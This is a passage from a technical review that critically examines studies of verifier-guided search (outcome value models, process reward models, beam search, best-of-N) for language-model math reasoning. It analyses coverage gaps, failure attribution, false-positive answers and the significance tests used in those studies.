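Yu and colleagues also broke down DeepSeekMath 7B's MATH results by difficulty level. The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, so a negative number means repeated sampling solved more problems. For the last two rows, they left the level in question out of training.

| Test problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
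|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

MATH500 has 43 problems at Level 1, 90 at Level 2, 105 at Level 3, 128 at Level 4 and 134 at Level 5. When the results for each level are weighted by these counts, OVM-guided search goes from 16 points ahead of repeated sampling with one solution to 16 points behind with 32. PRM-guided search goes from 11 points ahead to 36 behind, a larger deficit than the "nearly 30%" that Yu and colleagues give for MATH as a whole.

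When each method produces one solution, search improves most over sampling on problems of medium difficulty and least on the hardest problems, at Level 5. Level 1 problems leave less room for improvement because a single sample already solves many of them. At Level 5, the generator may not produce a valid step, or the verifier may fail to identify one.

With 32 solutions, the OVM's deficit grows with each level, from 3.1 points at Level 1 to 23.9 at Level 5. The Level 1 deficit is an average of 1.3 problems out of 43 per run, so the two methods are practically tied there. At Level 5 the deficit is 32 problems out of 134, which is much too large to be explained by a few unlucky samples.

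The PRM's results are less regular. Its deficit grows steeply up to Level 3, hardly changes at Level 4 and is smaller at Level 5. Yu and colleagues describe both verifiers' deficits as growing approximately monotonically with difficulty, which is accurate for the OVM but overstates the trend for the PRM. The PRM's deficit is much smaller on the easy problems than on the rest.

The smaller deficit at Level 5 may not mean that the PRM works better there. The deficit can't exceed the coverage of repeated sampling, which falls as problems get harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that 32 samples cover 85% of Level 4 problems and 50% of Level 5 problems. With a deficit of 43.8 points at Level 4, the search would solve about half as many problems as repeated sampling. With a deficit of 37.8 points at Level 5, it would solve only about a quarter as many. The table gives only the differences,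 not each method's coverage, so this possibility remains open.

The same arithmetic has the opposite effect at the low levels. If both methods solve nearly every Level 1 problem, the difference between them has to be small, however badly the verifier does on the few that remain. This limit probably explains some of the rise in the difference from Level 1 to Level 3.

Difficulty also combines several causes: on harder problems, the generator writes fewer valid steps, the verifier may recognise them less reliably, and solutions are likely to be longer, which gives the search more opportunities to drop the last valid path. Pruning can still help on long solutions if the chance of keeping a valid path at each step stays high, but on MATH that chance presumably falls as the problems get harder.

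Yu and colleagues point out that people use search mainly for problems that a generator rarely solves by itself, but with a budget of 32 solutions, search falls furthest behind repeated sampling on those problems.

### Holding out a difficulty level

In the out-of-distribution tests in the last two rows of the table, the OVM's deficit at 32 solutions grows from 19.3 to 25.8 points at Level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 at Level 5. The increases amount to about 8 of the 128 Level 4 problems and 12 of the 134 Level 5 problems. Averaging three runs reduces the noise from sampling solutions, but all the runs use the same test problems, so differences of this size are only suggestive. The OVM's lead with one solution also shrinks. At Level 5 it falls from 7.0 points to 1.2, so an OVM that has never trained on Level 5 problems barely helps on them even when the search returns a single solution.

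Leaving Level 4 out of the verifier's training data hurts performance almost as much as leaving out Level 5. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a verifier trained on Levels 3 and 5 to do fairly well on Level 4.

The PRM's results hardly change. Its deficit grows by 2.3 points at Level 4 and 1.3 points at Level 5, or about three and two problems respectively. With one solution at Level 5, its lead doubles from 2.5 points to 5.0, a change of only three or four problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar problems make matters worse for both kinds of verifier. Their evidence is reasonable for the OVM but very thin for the PRM.

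The difference has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. A PRM judges single steps, and a line of algebra in a Level 5 solution may look much like one in a Level 3 solution, so what the PRM learns could carry over between levels. Or the PRM may already have been so far behind, at around 40 points, that it had little room to get worse.

A more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues withheld Level 5 from the generator's training as well as the verifier's. The generator will therefore probably write fewer valid steps for Level 5 problems. The earlier calculations showed that an equally good verifier is more likely to discard every valid path when valid paths are rare. The OVM's extra 8.9 points at Level 5 could therefore come from a less reliable verifier, a weaker generator, or both. Training the generator on all five levels and withholding Level 5 only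 from the verifier would isolate the verifier's effect.

Holding out a level also shrinks the training set. Level 5 accounts for roughly 30% of the MATH training problems and Level 4 for more than 20%. A verifier trained on fewer problems might be worse at every level, including those it was trained on, which could explain why leaving out Level 4 hurt performance so much. A control that removed the same number of problems at random would have shown whether this was the cause.

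The held-out problems were "unfamiliar" only in a limited sense. DeepSeekMath 7B had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text before this training, and the problems came from the same competitions as the training set, with the same style and kind of answers. The test measures a modest shift in difficulty, and problems from a different field could affect a verifier much more or in other ways.

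### Equal solutions, unequal work

Yu and colleagues match the two methods by the number of finished solutions, which leaves out most of the computation the search uses. To return one solution, the search generates eight candidates at every step and discards seven. A ten-step solution therefore requires generating about 80 steps, as many as eight complete samples of the same length. At b = 32, the search generates up to 256 candidates per step, compared with 32 for repeated sampling. The verifier, a model of the same size as the generator, also processes every candidate.

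Comparing the methods at equal computing time would therefore make the search look worse. With the OVM on MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search at four solutions. A search that returns one solution covers fewer problems than a search that returns four, so four ordinary samples also cover more problems than the one-solution search. But the one-solution search generates about as much text as eight samples. Measured by the amount of text generated, the search was never ahead in coverage on MATH with this verifier. The estimate is rough because steps differ in length and a search may prefer longer or shorter ones, but an eightfold difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

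The same reasoning supports a slightly weaker conclusion for the PRM on GSM8K. Repeated sampling took the lead only by the time it had sampled 16 solutions, which takes about as much compute as a search that returns two. A search that returns one solution could still do better than eight samples.

Coverage favors repeated sampling, however, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight samples is right, even if all eight answers differ. The search returns only one solution. For someone who needs a single answer, the natural comparisons at equal compute are a majority vote over eight samples and best-of-N with eight solutions. A 20-point lead over one random sample is unimpressive for a method that does eight times the work. Cinquin and colleagues compared PRM-guided tree search with best-of-N and found no statistically significant advantage, although the tree search used more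 compute.

### Who picks the right answer?

Coverage at 32 solutions assumes a perfect judge that always finds the correct solution if there is one. Yu and colleagues defend the measure partly by pointing to fields where such a judge exists, such as automatic theorem proving and code generation. Theorem proving is a convincing example because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

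Code is less clear-cut, because programmers usually judge a program by running tests, which can miss errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2026) examines a system that keeps sampling until a solution passes an imperfect check, and finds that accuracy is limited however much computing time the system uses.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a sample is correct with probability $p$, that correct samples always pass the check, and that wrong samples pass with probability $f$. The first sample to pass is then correct with probability

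$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

Accuracy under this formula does not depend on the number of samples. If $p$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.1, accuracy is about 71%. On a harder problem with $p$ = 0.02 and the same $f$, it is about 17%. Coverage on that problem still approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because one of them will eventually be correct.

School mathematics is even further from having a perfect verifier, because new problems, unlike benchmark problems, come without official answers. Brown and colleagues' results on MATH showed that accuracy can then fall far short of coverage, so a lead of 20 or 30 points for repeated sampling might be much smaller if an imperfect verifier had to pick from the 32 solutions.

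It isn't clear which method would lose more when the verifier chooses the final solution. The verifier has already scored the wrong solutions that survive a guided search highly at every step, so it would be bad at telling them from correct ones at the end. Repeated sampling produces many wrong solutions that a verifier can easily reject, but the verifier could still miss a correct solution that it scores too low.

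Correct answers reached by luck, without a valid argument, also inflate coverage. Wang, Yang and colleagues study how common they are in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. If a generator has a 1% chance of hitting the right answer by accident, 32 independent samples have about a 28% chance of including at least one such answer. A beam whose 32 solutions share most of their steps makes fewer separate guesses, so it has fewer chances to be right by accident. Luck may therefore explain part of repeated sampling's lead on hard problems, although a 40-point gap seems too large for luck alone to explain.

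### Other verifiers and longer solutions

Yu and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter verifiers and did not vary the amount of training data, which was about 750,000 sampled solutions for the MATH OVM. They acknowledge that bigger verifiers or more data might reduce the failures.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces. The model can score a solution at any token, so the text does not have to be divided into steps. The paper used it to guide DeepSeek models that write long chains of reasoning. The search compares blocks of text, and a weighted majority vote over the finished solutions gives the answer. This system improved faster with additional computing time than plain majority voting did.

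The two results are compatible. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it can fail on harder problems where wrong answers are popular, even when coverage is high. A guided search could therefore be more accurate than majority voting and still solve fewer problems than a perfect judge would by picking from independent samples. The comparison also changes the verifier, its training data, the generator and the size of the units the search compares, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

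In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently outperform methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. They attribute this to the expected quality of the steps, which either falls from the start or rises to a peak and then falls. A search that continues past the peak chooses among steadily worse candidates, and even a perfect ranking can only select the best of what the generator produced.

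## Tracing failed searches to discarded correct paths

Coverage figures show how often a guided search fails, but not where it went wrong. A search that returns only wrong solutions may have discarded a valid path at the second step, or the generator may never have produced one. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues checked which candidates at each step of the failed searches could still have led to the right answer.

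### Two ways to lose the correct path

The check has the generator complete the solution from a candidate's partial path, 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. The path counts as valid if at least one completion reaches the official answer. *Math-Shepherd* uses the same rule for its "hard" training labels.

With these labels, we can look for the step where a failed search lost its last valid path. If any candidate at that step was valid, the loss was a selection failure. If none was, it was a generation failure, which even a perfect verifier could not have prevented at that step.

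Yu and colleagues counted both kinds of failure in searches guided by an outcome value model (OVM), with b = 8 and K = 64. Selection failures, in which the generator wrote a usable step but the search discarded it, made up 77% to 89% of failures across the settings they tested.

The percentages may understate the verifier's share of failures, because some failures attributed to generation result from the verifier's earlier choices. Suppose the verifier keeps a valid path that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and drops one that succeeds nine times in ten. This step doesn't count as a verifier failure, because a valid path survived. If none of the next candidates is valid, the search counts as a generation failure, although the verifier's earlier choice caused it.

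Yu and colleagues measured the split only for the OVM, although on MATH the process reward model (PRM) fell further behind repeated sampling than the OVM did. An OVM's score estimates nearly the same thing as the check, so an OVM that drops every valid path has misjudged what it is meant to estimate. A PRM trained to judge correctness might instead keep many paths whose steps are correct but don't lead to the answer. Its searches could then show a larger share of generation failures, so the 77 to 89% range can't be assumed to apply to PRMs.

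### The first step alone

At later steps, the candidates depend on what the search kept earlier, so Yu and colleagues tested the first step separately to exclude the effect of earlier choices. The generator wrote up to 256 opening steps for a problem, the verifier picked the b it rated best, and they checked whether any of those was valid. They compared the verifier with a perfect selector, which picks a valid step whenever there is one.

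The perfect selector succeeded on more problems as the number of candidates grew, but the verifier's choice improved little, levelled off or got worse, depending on the setting. Keeping more steps narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it.

The perfect selector's curve can't fall, because adding candidates never removes a valid one. The perfect selector also benefits from luck, because it gets more attempts. If each of 256 candidates gets 16 completions, it has 4,096 chances to reach a right answer, while the eight steps the verifier keeps have 128. Suppose every opening step is equally good and the generator reaches the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. The perfect selector would still succeed about 98% of the time and the verifier about 12%.

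If all openings were equally good, the verifier's curve would stay flat as the pool grew, so a flat curve is weaker evidence of bad ranking than it looks. A falling curve is stronger evidence, because enlarging a pool of equally good openings couldn't make the chosen ones worse, apart from sampling noise. A real decline means that the highest-scoring steps in a large pool are less likely to be valid than those in a small one, which can happen when a verifier greatly overrates a few bad candidates.

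### Where valid paths are few

Yu and colleagues found that selection failures cluster at steps where the valid fraction is low, as Joo and Klabjan's bound predicts. This helps explain why guided search with 32 solutions did so badly on Level 5 problems, where valid steps are scarcer.

However, any selection method would produce some clustering, even a random one. The table gives the probability that 8 candidates chosen at random from 64 include no valid path.

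| Valid paths among 64 | Chance that 8 random picks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 8.5% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

Measuring how much the verifier outperforms random choice at each fraction of valid candidates would be more informative. At steps with four valid candidates, a verifier that discarded every valid path half the time would be only slightly better than chance, while one that did so 10% of the time would be useful despite the difficult selection. Both would fail mostly at steps with few valid paths. The clustering of failures at these steps supports a shortage of valid paths as a cause of failure, but it doesn't show that the verifier judges paths less accurately on hard problems.

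### What a few completions can miss

If the generator rarely succeeds from a path, every completion may fail and the path may count as invalid. If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the path counts as valid with probability $1-(1-p)^m$, the chance that at least one of $m$ completions succeeds.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Detected by 4 completions | Detected by 16 completions |
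|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |

Research on training labels shows that correct steps are marked wrong in practice. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on eight completions per step with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. They also measured how often each of four open models solved each problem from scratch. When a model seldom solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because its completions failed even when they started from correct steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also describes correct steps that look wrong after a limited number of failed completions.

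The labels can also mark incorrect steps as correct. A capable Qwen model often placed the first error too late on problems it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to repair mistakes. Such labels are wrong about whether a step is correct, but they are right for tracing a search, because a path that the generator can repair can still lead to the correct answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call estimates from eight completions crude and highly variable. They had a large language model judge the same solutions and kept only those where its judgement and the completions agreed on the location of the first error, which was about 40% of the data. The other 60% includes the judge's own mistakes and errors that the generator could repair, so it isn't the error rate of the completion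 method. It does show that judging whether a step is correct often gives a different result from estimating whether the path can still succeed.

Missed valid paths can distort the split between generation and selection failures in either direction. If the check misses every valid candidate at a step, a selection failure looks like a generation failure. If it misses the valid paths that the verifier kept but detects one that the verifier dropped, the count wrongly includes a selection failure.

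The second mistake is likely on hard problems because a search with b = 8 and K = 64 keeps only 8 candidates and drops 56. Suppose all 64 have the same 1% chance of success, so the verifier cannot make a wrong choice. With 16 completions per path, the check would find no success among the 8 kept paths about 28% of the time, and it would almost always find at least one among the 56 dropped paths. It would therefore wrongly record a selection failure at about 28% of such steps. With 4 completions per path, the figure is about 65%.

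On most GSM8K problems, a path's chance of success is much higher than 1%. But failed searches come disproportionately from the problems that are hardest for a generator, where low success rates are common. Running the same check on a search that keeps eight candidates at random would show how much of the 77 to 89% comes from this effect.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A completion can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, which researchers call a false positive. If a dropped candidate counts as valid only because of a false positive, the count includes a selection failure even though the candidate was not worth selecting.

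False positives seem to be rare on easy problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found one that came from incorrect reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) hand-checked answers to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each level. The estimated share of correct answers with faulty reasoning was under 5% at Level 1, 15% at Level 4 and 30% at Level 5, and 8% on average.

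The same work also examined problems where majority voting over 256 samples failed but only one sample had the right answer. About 30% of those right answers were false positives. The rule that Yu and colleagues used relies on similarly thin evidence, since it accepts a path after one success in 16.

More accurate models can still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) used a trained model to estimate the rate of these false positives and found that it fell to about 20% as accuracy rose, then stayed there. Zhang and colleagues had people inspect correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that faulty reasoning became more common from GSM8K through MATH to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

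Wang and colleagues checked answers to 90 AIME problems for false positives, using best-of-N with 256 solutions. False positives made up 16.0% of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and 25.9% of those from a related model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers only. Given the two models' accuracy, these are about 4 of 25 correct answers and 7 of 27, so the difference may be due to chance.

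They also found false positives when a PRM guided the search step by step, and generating more solutions did not eliminate them. False positives were much more common among the correct answers counted in coverage than among those chosen by best-of-N. A model that writes long chains of reasoning did better. Only 2 of its 69 correct AIME answers had errors in the written solution, and the longer reasoning behind both was correct. But many of its written solutions left out so much detail that they were hard to check.

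Some false positives may occur because the model has memorized the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes solutions that go through invalid steps and then suddenly state the correct result. When a model with 4 billion parameters had to answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had made one of these sudden jumps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

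Mang and colleagues consider memorised answers a likely contributor, since competition problems have far too many possible answers for blind guessing to work this often. Partly memorised answers especially undermine the completion check, because the generator could produce them from almost any partial path. A wrong opening would then count as valid if at least one of 16 attempts produced the answer.

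Mang and colleagues also measured how much such answers add to coverage. With 1,024 samples on the 2024 AIME, the same model produced a right answer with sound reasoning for 26.7% of problems, but its coverage was 31.2 percentage points higher. Stronger models also produced false positives on 32 questions chosen because the small model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. False positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't apply to ordinary problems, because the selection favoured questions that invite shortcuts.

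Many of the dropped "valid" paths may have been flawed, but the verifier probably didn't drop them because of their flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers on 94 MATH solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in only 9.6% of them, compared with 50.0% for one trained on human labels. An OVM's training gives it even less basis for detecting such errors, because its labels mark any path that ends in the right answer as correct.

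For selection failures to make up less than half of all failures, about 35% of the recorded ones would have to be spurious in the setting where their share is 77%, and about 44% in the setting where it is 89%. On GSM8K, false positives alone are much too rare for that. On hard MATH problems, their rate is about 30%, which is close to the lower threshold. The risk is greater because failures cluster at steps with few valid candidates, where one or two lucky completions can decide the label. The unequal numbers of kept and dropped paths add to the uncertainty. It is reasonable to conclude that ranking errors cause many failed searches, but their exact share is uncertain on the hardest problems.

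### Survivors with the same ancestors

Even an accurate split wouldn't explain the whole coverage gap between guided search and repeated sampling, because pruning also reduces variety. Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates at random at each step, and each kept path has eight continuations. Two paths kept at the same step then share a parent with probability 7/63, or one in nine. After ten rounds, two finished solutions have a 69% chance of descending from the same one of the original eight paths. A verifier that gives similar scores to continuations of the same path would raise that chance.

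The search in Yu and colleagues' experiments gives priority to steps that don't duplicate one another. This reduces duplicates, but two steps can still express the same idea in different words, and later steps can differ while all depending on the same opening.

If the surviving paths all share the same poor start, the check may record the failure only several steps later, when the last valid path disappears. Its label won't show that the search had already narrowed to paths with that one start.

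An experiment could separate the two causes by keeping the same verifier and changing only which paths compete with each other. Diverse Verifier Tree Search, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, grows the initial paths into independent subtrees, so the descendants of one path can't displace those of another. Any gain in coverage over ordinary beam search, with the same generator, verifier and amount of computation, would give an estimate of how much coverage beam search loses when its paths become less varied.

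## One process reward model tested on 23 mathematics benchmarks

For someone who needs a single answer and has no perfect judge, the useful comparison is between using a verifier to guide the search and using it to choose among complete, independent solutions. Cinquin and colleagues compared the two in October 2025 with one pair of models. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics. The process reward model (PRM) was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained from a copy of that generator.

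The 23 benchmarks range from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions. They include GSM8K, MATH, several sets from the Chinese university entrance exam (GaoKao) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The pairing should suit the PRM, since it was trained on solutions by Qwen's own mathematics models.

### How far to trust a score

Which search works best depends on how far one can trust the PRM's scores on unfinished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues consider three scenarios.

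Suppose first that the PRM correctly ranks candidate steps by their chance of leading to a correct, properly reasoned solution. The best method is then greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring step each time, and a wider beam would add nothing. The one difficulty is that a generator can write endlessly many next steps, so the search has to decide when it has sampled enough. Cinquin and colleagues designed an adaptive method for this. If $m$ is the highest score so far, $f$ the unknown score of the next candidate and $c$ the cost of generating it, the search keeps sampling as long as

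$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f - m)] > c.$$

Suppose half of all candidates score 0.9 and the rest score 0.5. While the best score so far is 0.5, another sample raises it by 0.2 on average, which is more than $c = 0.05$, so the search continues. Once the best score is 0.9, another sample can't raise it, so the search moves on to the next step. In practice, the method has to estimate the distribution from the scores so far.

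The PRM might instead be reliable only on finished solutions. In that case, the search should ignore the PRM's scores on partial paths and return the finished solution with the highest score, as best-of-N does. The version of Monte Carlo tree search that Cinquin and colleagues used also relies only on final scores. It picks a promising partial path, adds some next steps, has the generator complete the solution, and scores the result. It then averages these scores back along the path to decide where to explore next.

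In the last scenario, scores on partial paths are useful but noisy. Beam search handles this noise better than greedy search, because a good path only has to score among the top few at each step. Maximising a noisy score isn't obviously the right goal, though, and Cinquin and colleagues leave open what a search should maximise instead.

### Accuracy and cost

Best-of-8 returned the solution whose last step scored highest. Beam search kept four paths and sampled six continuations of each. Best-first search, which never permanently discards a path, always extended the highest-scoring unexpanded path anywhere in its tree. The p-values in the table compare each method's accuracy with that of best-of-8.

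| Method | Average accuracy | p-value | Text generated (best-of-8 = 1) | Problems with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, cumulative scores | 71.9% | 0.189 | 2.6 | 96.5% |
| Beam search, latest score only | 71.8% | 0.126 | 2.5 | 98.7% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.043 | 0.7 | 97.9% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 0.039 | 2.3 | 98.2% |
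| Adaptive search, rising cost | 71.4% | 0.013 | 1.7 | 98.5% |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 1.0 | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 | 10.9 | 97.8% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | under 0.001 | 8.0 | 52.7% |

No search had a higher average than best-of-8, and most generated far more text. But greedy search with six candidates generated about a third less text than best-of-8 and came within 1.1 points of its average. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 more than tripled the text without improving accuracy, and the adaptive method didn't help either. Both should have worked well if the PRM ranked steps correctly. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM falls somewhere between the other two scenarios.

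A perfect judge choosing among the eight solutions would have reached 79.8%. Cinquin and colleagues take the 7-point gap as evidence that the generator writes correct solutions that the PRM fails to rank first. Some of the gap probably comes from lucky guesses. It is 16 to 19 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks (AQuA, GaoKao Math QA and MMLU STEM) but averages 5.5 on the other 20. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time, and a perfect judge would pick it. The gap is also measured on finished solutions, so it is weak evidence of how well the PRM ranks partial ones.

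Best-first search also did badly, but because it reached an answer on only about half the problems. It probably kept going back to short paths, which score well because they contain fewer steps that could be wrong. A variant meant to favour deeper paths got 48.1%. As printed, its formula multiplies the score by the number of steps remaining, which would favour shallow paths, so either the formula is misprinted or the variant did the opposite of what was intended.

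One benchmark distorts the average for Monte Carlo tree search. The method scored 31.7% on MMLU STEM, against 74.0% for best-of-8, but averaged 73.0% on the other 22 benchmarks, against 72.6% for best-of-8. Cinquin and colleagues don't explain the drop, but given the similar averages elsewhere, it looks more like a fault in that run than a weakness of the search. Even so, the method needed eleven times as much text for nearly the same result.

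With that much text, best-of-N could have sampled about 87 solutions per problem, though this might not have helped. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same generator and PRM, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, was 47.6% with 8 solutions and 51.4% with 64, but on Minerva Math it was 42.6% with 8 and 33.8% with 64. Majority voting was also less accurate on Minerva Math with 64 solutions than with 8, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

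The AIME results are the most favorable to tree search. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search with cumulative scores solved 14, and Monte Carlo tree search solved 15. The eight independent samples included a correct answer for only 13 problems, so both searches solved problems that no judge could have solved by choosing among those samples. This is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found on the hardest MATH problems with 32 solutions. But the AIME counts are tiny, and on the much larger OlympiadBench both searches were slightly behind best-of-8.

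### Reading the significance tests

Because every method was tested on the same benchmarks, it is better to compare them one benchmark at a time than by their averages. Each average has a standard error of about 5 points, which is large compared with the differences between methods, but most of that error comes from variation between benchmarks. Best-of-8, for example, solves 98.4% of MAWPS, a set of simple word problems, but 13.3% of AIME 2025.

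Cinquin and colleagues compare methods across the benchmarks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two methods on each benchmark, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks separately for positive and negative differences. If neither method is better, the two sums should be similar. The p-value is the probability of sums at least this unequal when there is no real difference, and Cinquin and colleagues call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

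Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-8 on 10 benchmarks, lost on 11 and tied on 2. Its average score was 1.5 points lower, but the difference has a p-value of 0.987. The test ranks the differences by size, so the 42-point loss on MMLU STEM counts only as the largest rank.

Beam search with cumulative scores averaged 0.8 points less than best-of-8. If we treat the 23 benchmarks as a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 2.8 points worse to 1.1 points better. A large advantage for this version of beam search is therefore unlikely, but it could still be slightly better or moderately worse, so the high p-value doesn't mean that the two methods are equally good.

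The low p-values also need caution because Cinquin and colleagues compared 15 methods or variants with best-of-8 and mention no correction for multiple tests. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.003. Best-first search would still be significantly worse than best-of-8, but greedy search, adaptive search and majority voting would not. They also chose best-of-8 as the reference because it had the highest average, which tends to overstate its advantage.

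The averages weight every benchmark equally, whatever its size. Two of the GaoKao sets have only 14 questions each, so one question in either set moves the average as much as 94 questions from GSM8K.

### Scores at early and late steps

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was right. They used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with one yes-or-no variable. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. If right and wrong solutions were equally common and their scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a right solution would outscore a wrong one 79% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 71% at 0.37.

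Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were least reliable for early steps, where beam search starts pruning. They describe this as reliability that "degrades with reasoning depth", but they counted steps backwards from the end of the solution. Joo and Klabjan cite the work to support their assumption that early scores are the noisiest, which fits the measurement. They also cite it as showing that tree search falls further behind best-of-N as the search gets deeper, but Cinquin and colleagues' results don't include that trend.

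The correlation could be lower at early steps even if the PRM judges them well, because a solution can start well and go wrong later. Suppose 70% of solutions get the first ten steps right, and 70% of those also get the last ten right, so that 49% end correctly. The scores of a PRM that judged every step perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with the outcome at the last step but only 0.64 ten steps earlier, which is a steeper fall than Cinquin and colleagues measured.

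Early scores may be weak because the PRM overlooks mistakes, in which case better training should help. They may also be weak because the outcome is still undecided at that point. Zhan and colleagues' limit on AUC would then apply to any PRM, but early pruning may do little harm because the discarded openings are about as promising as the ones kept. Completing the solution many times from each early step, as Yu and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

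The average solution had 9.7 steps, so only longer-than-average solutions have a score ten steps before the end. These probably belong to harder problems. Part of the fall from 0.5 to 0.37 may therefore also come from comparing different sets of problems.

### Familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues treat GSM8K and MATH as familiar to the PRM and the other 21 benchmarks as out-of-distribution. The correlation was higher on the two familiar benchmarks at most distances from the end of a solution. About 30 steps before the end, it was similarly low for both groups. Very few solutions are that long, so this part of the comparison is less certain.

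For scores on the last step, the correlation was 0.56 on GSM8K, 0.71 on MATH, and 0.47 on average across the other benchmarks. Among those others, it ranged from 0.14 on CARP_EN (algebra problems) to 0.70 on SVAMP (simple word problems). Six of the supposedly unfamiliar benchmarks had a higher correlation than GSM8K, including AIME 2024 at 0.62. The gap between the groups is therefore mostly due to MATH, and the PRM's final scores aren't consistently less informative on hard problems.

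Correlations from different benchmarks are also hard to compare, because they depend on how often the generator is right. If a PRM's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with correctness when half the solutions are right, the same separation between right and wrong solutions gives a correlation of only 0.16 when 98% are right. The generator solves about 96% of GSM8K, so a correlation of 0.56 there means the PRM separates right from wrong solutions very well. The raw correlations may understate how much better it does on GSM8K than on harder benchmarks.

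It is also unclear how unfamiliar the other 21 benchmarks are. Cinquin and colleagues say that the PRM was trained on GSM8K and MATH, but Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of about 500,000 problems. The training sets of GSM8K and MATH together contain only about 15,000. Many of the remaining problems could resemble those in the "unfamiliar" benchmarks.

Knowing where a PRM is unreliable may not be enough to improve the search. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a second model that predicts when the PRM's scores are likely to be wrong, so that the search can generate more candidates at those points. The predictions were good on new data similar to the training data. But the search only matched ordinary beam search when the generator was an instruction-tuned model, and did consistently worse when it was a reasoning model.

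### Correlation and ranking

Cinquin and colleagues' correlations combine solutions to many problems, so, like Zhan and colleagues' pooled AUC, they can be high even when a PRM ranks paths for the same problem badly. In a mild example from the results, rating each solution by its lowest step score gave the highest correlation on 14 of the 23 benchmarks, but best-of-8 was slightly more accurate with the last step's score (72.7% against 72.2%, not a significant difference).

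Many PRMs also give nearly the same score to every promising path. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports that GenPRM-7B, another PRM, mostly gave scores close to 0 or 1 during searches on Level 5 MATH problems and AIME. Such scores can correlate well with correctness but still be of little use for choosing among 20 paths that all score about 0.99.

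A PRM's scores can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, scored steps after only 64 tokens and found that these early scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the same PRM's later scores. Dropping weak candidates at that point saves a lot of computing time, but if the PRM overrates a finished step, it will usually overrate the first half too.

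Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured ranking within a problem directly. They paired each correct solution with each incorrect solution to the same problem and counted how often the incorrect one scored at least as high. If that happens with probability $p$ when a model scores the pair repeatedly, the error splits into two parts:

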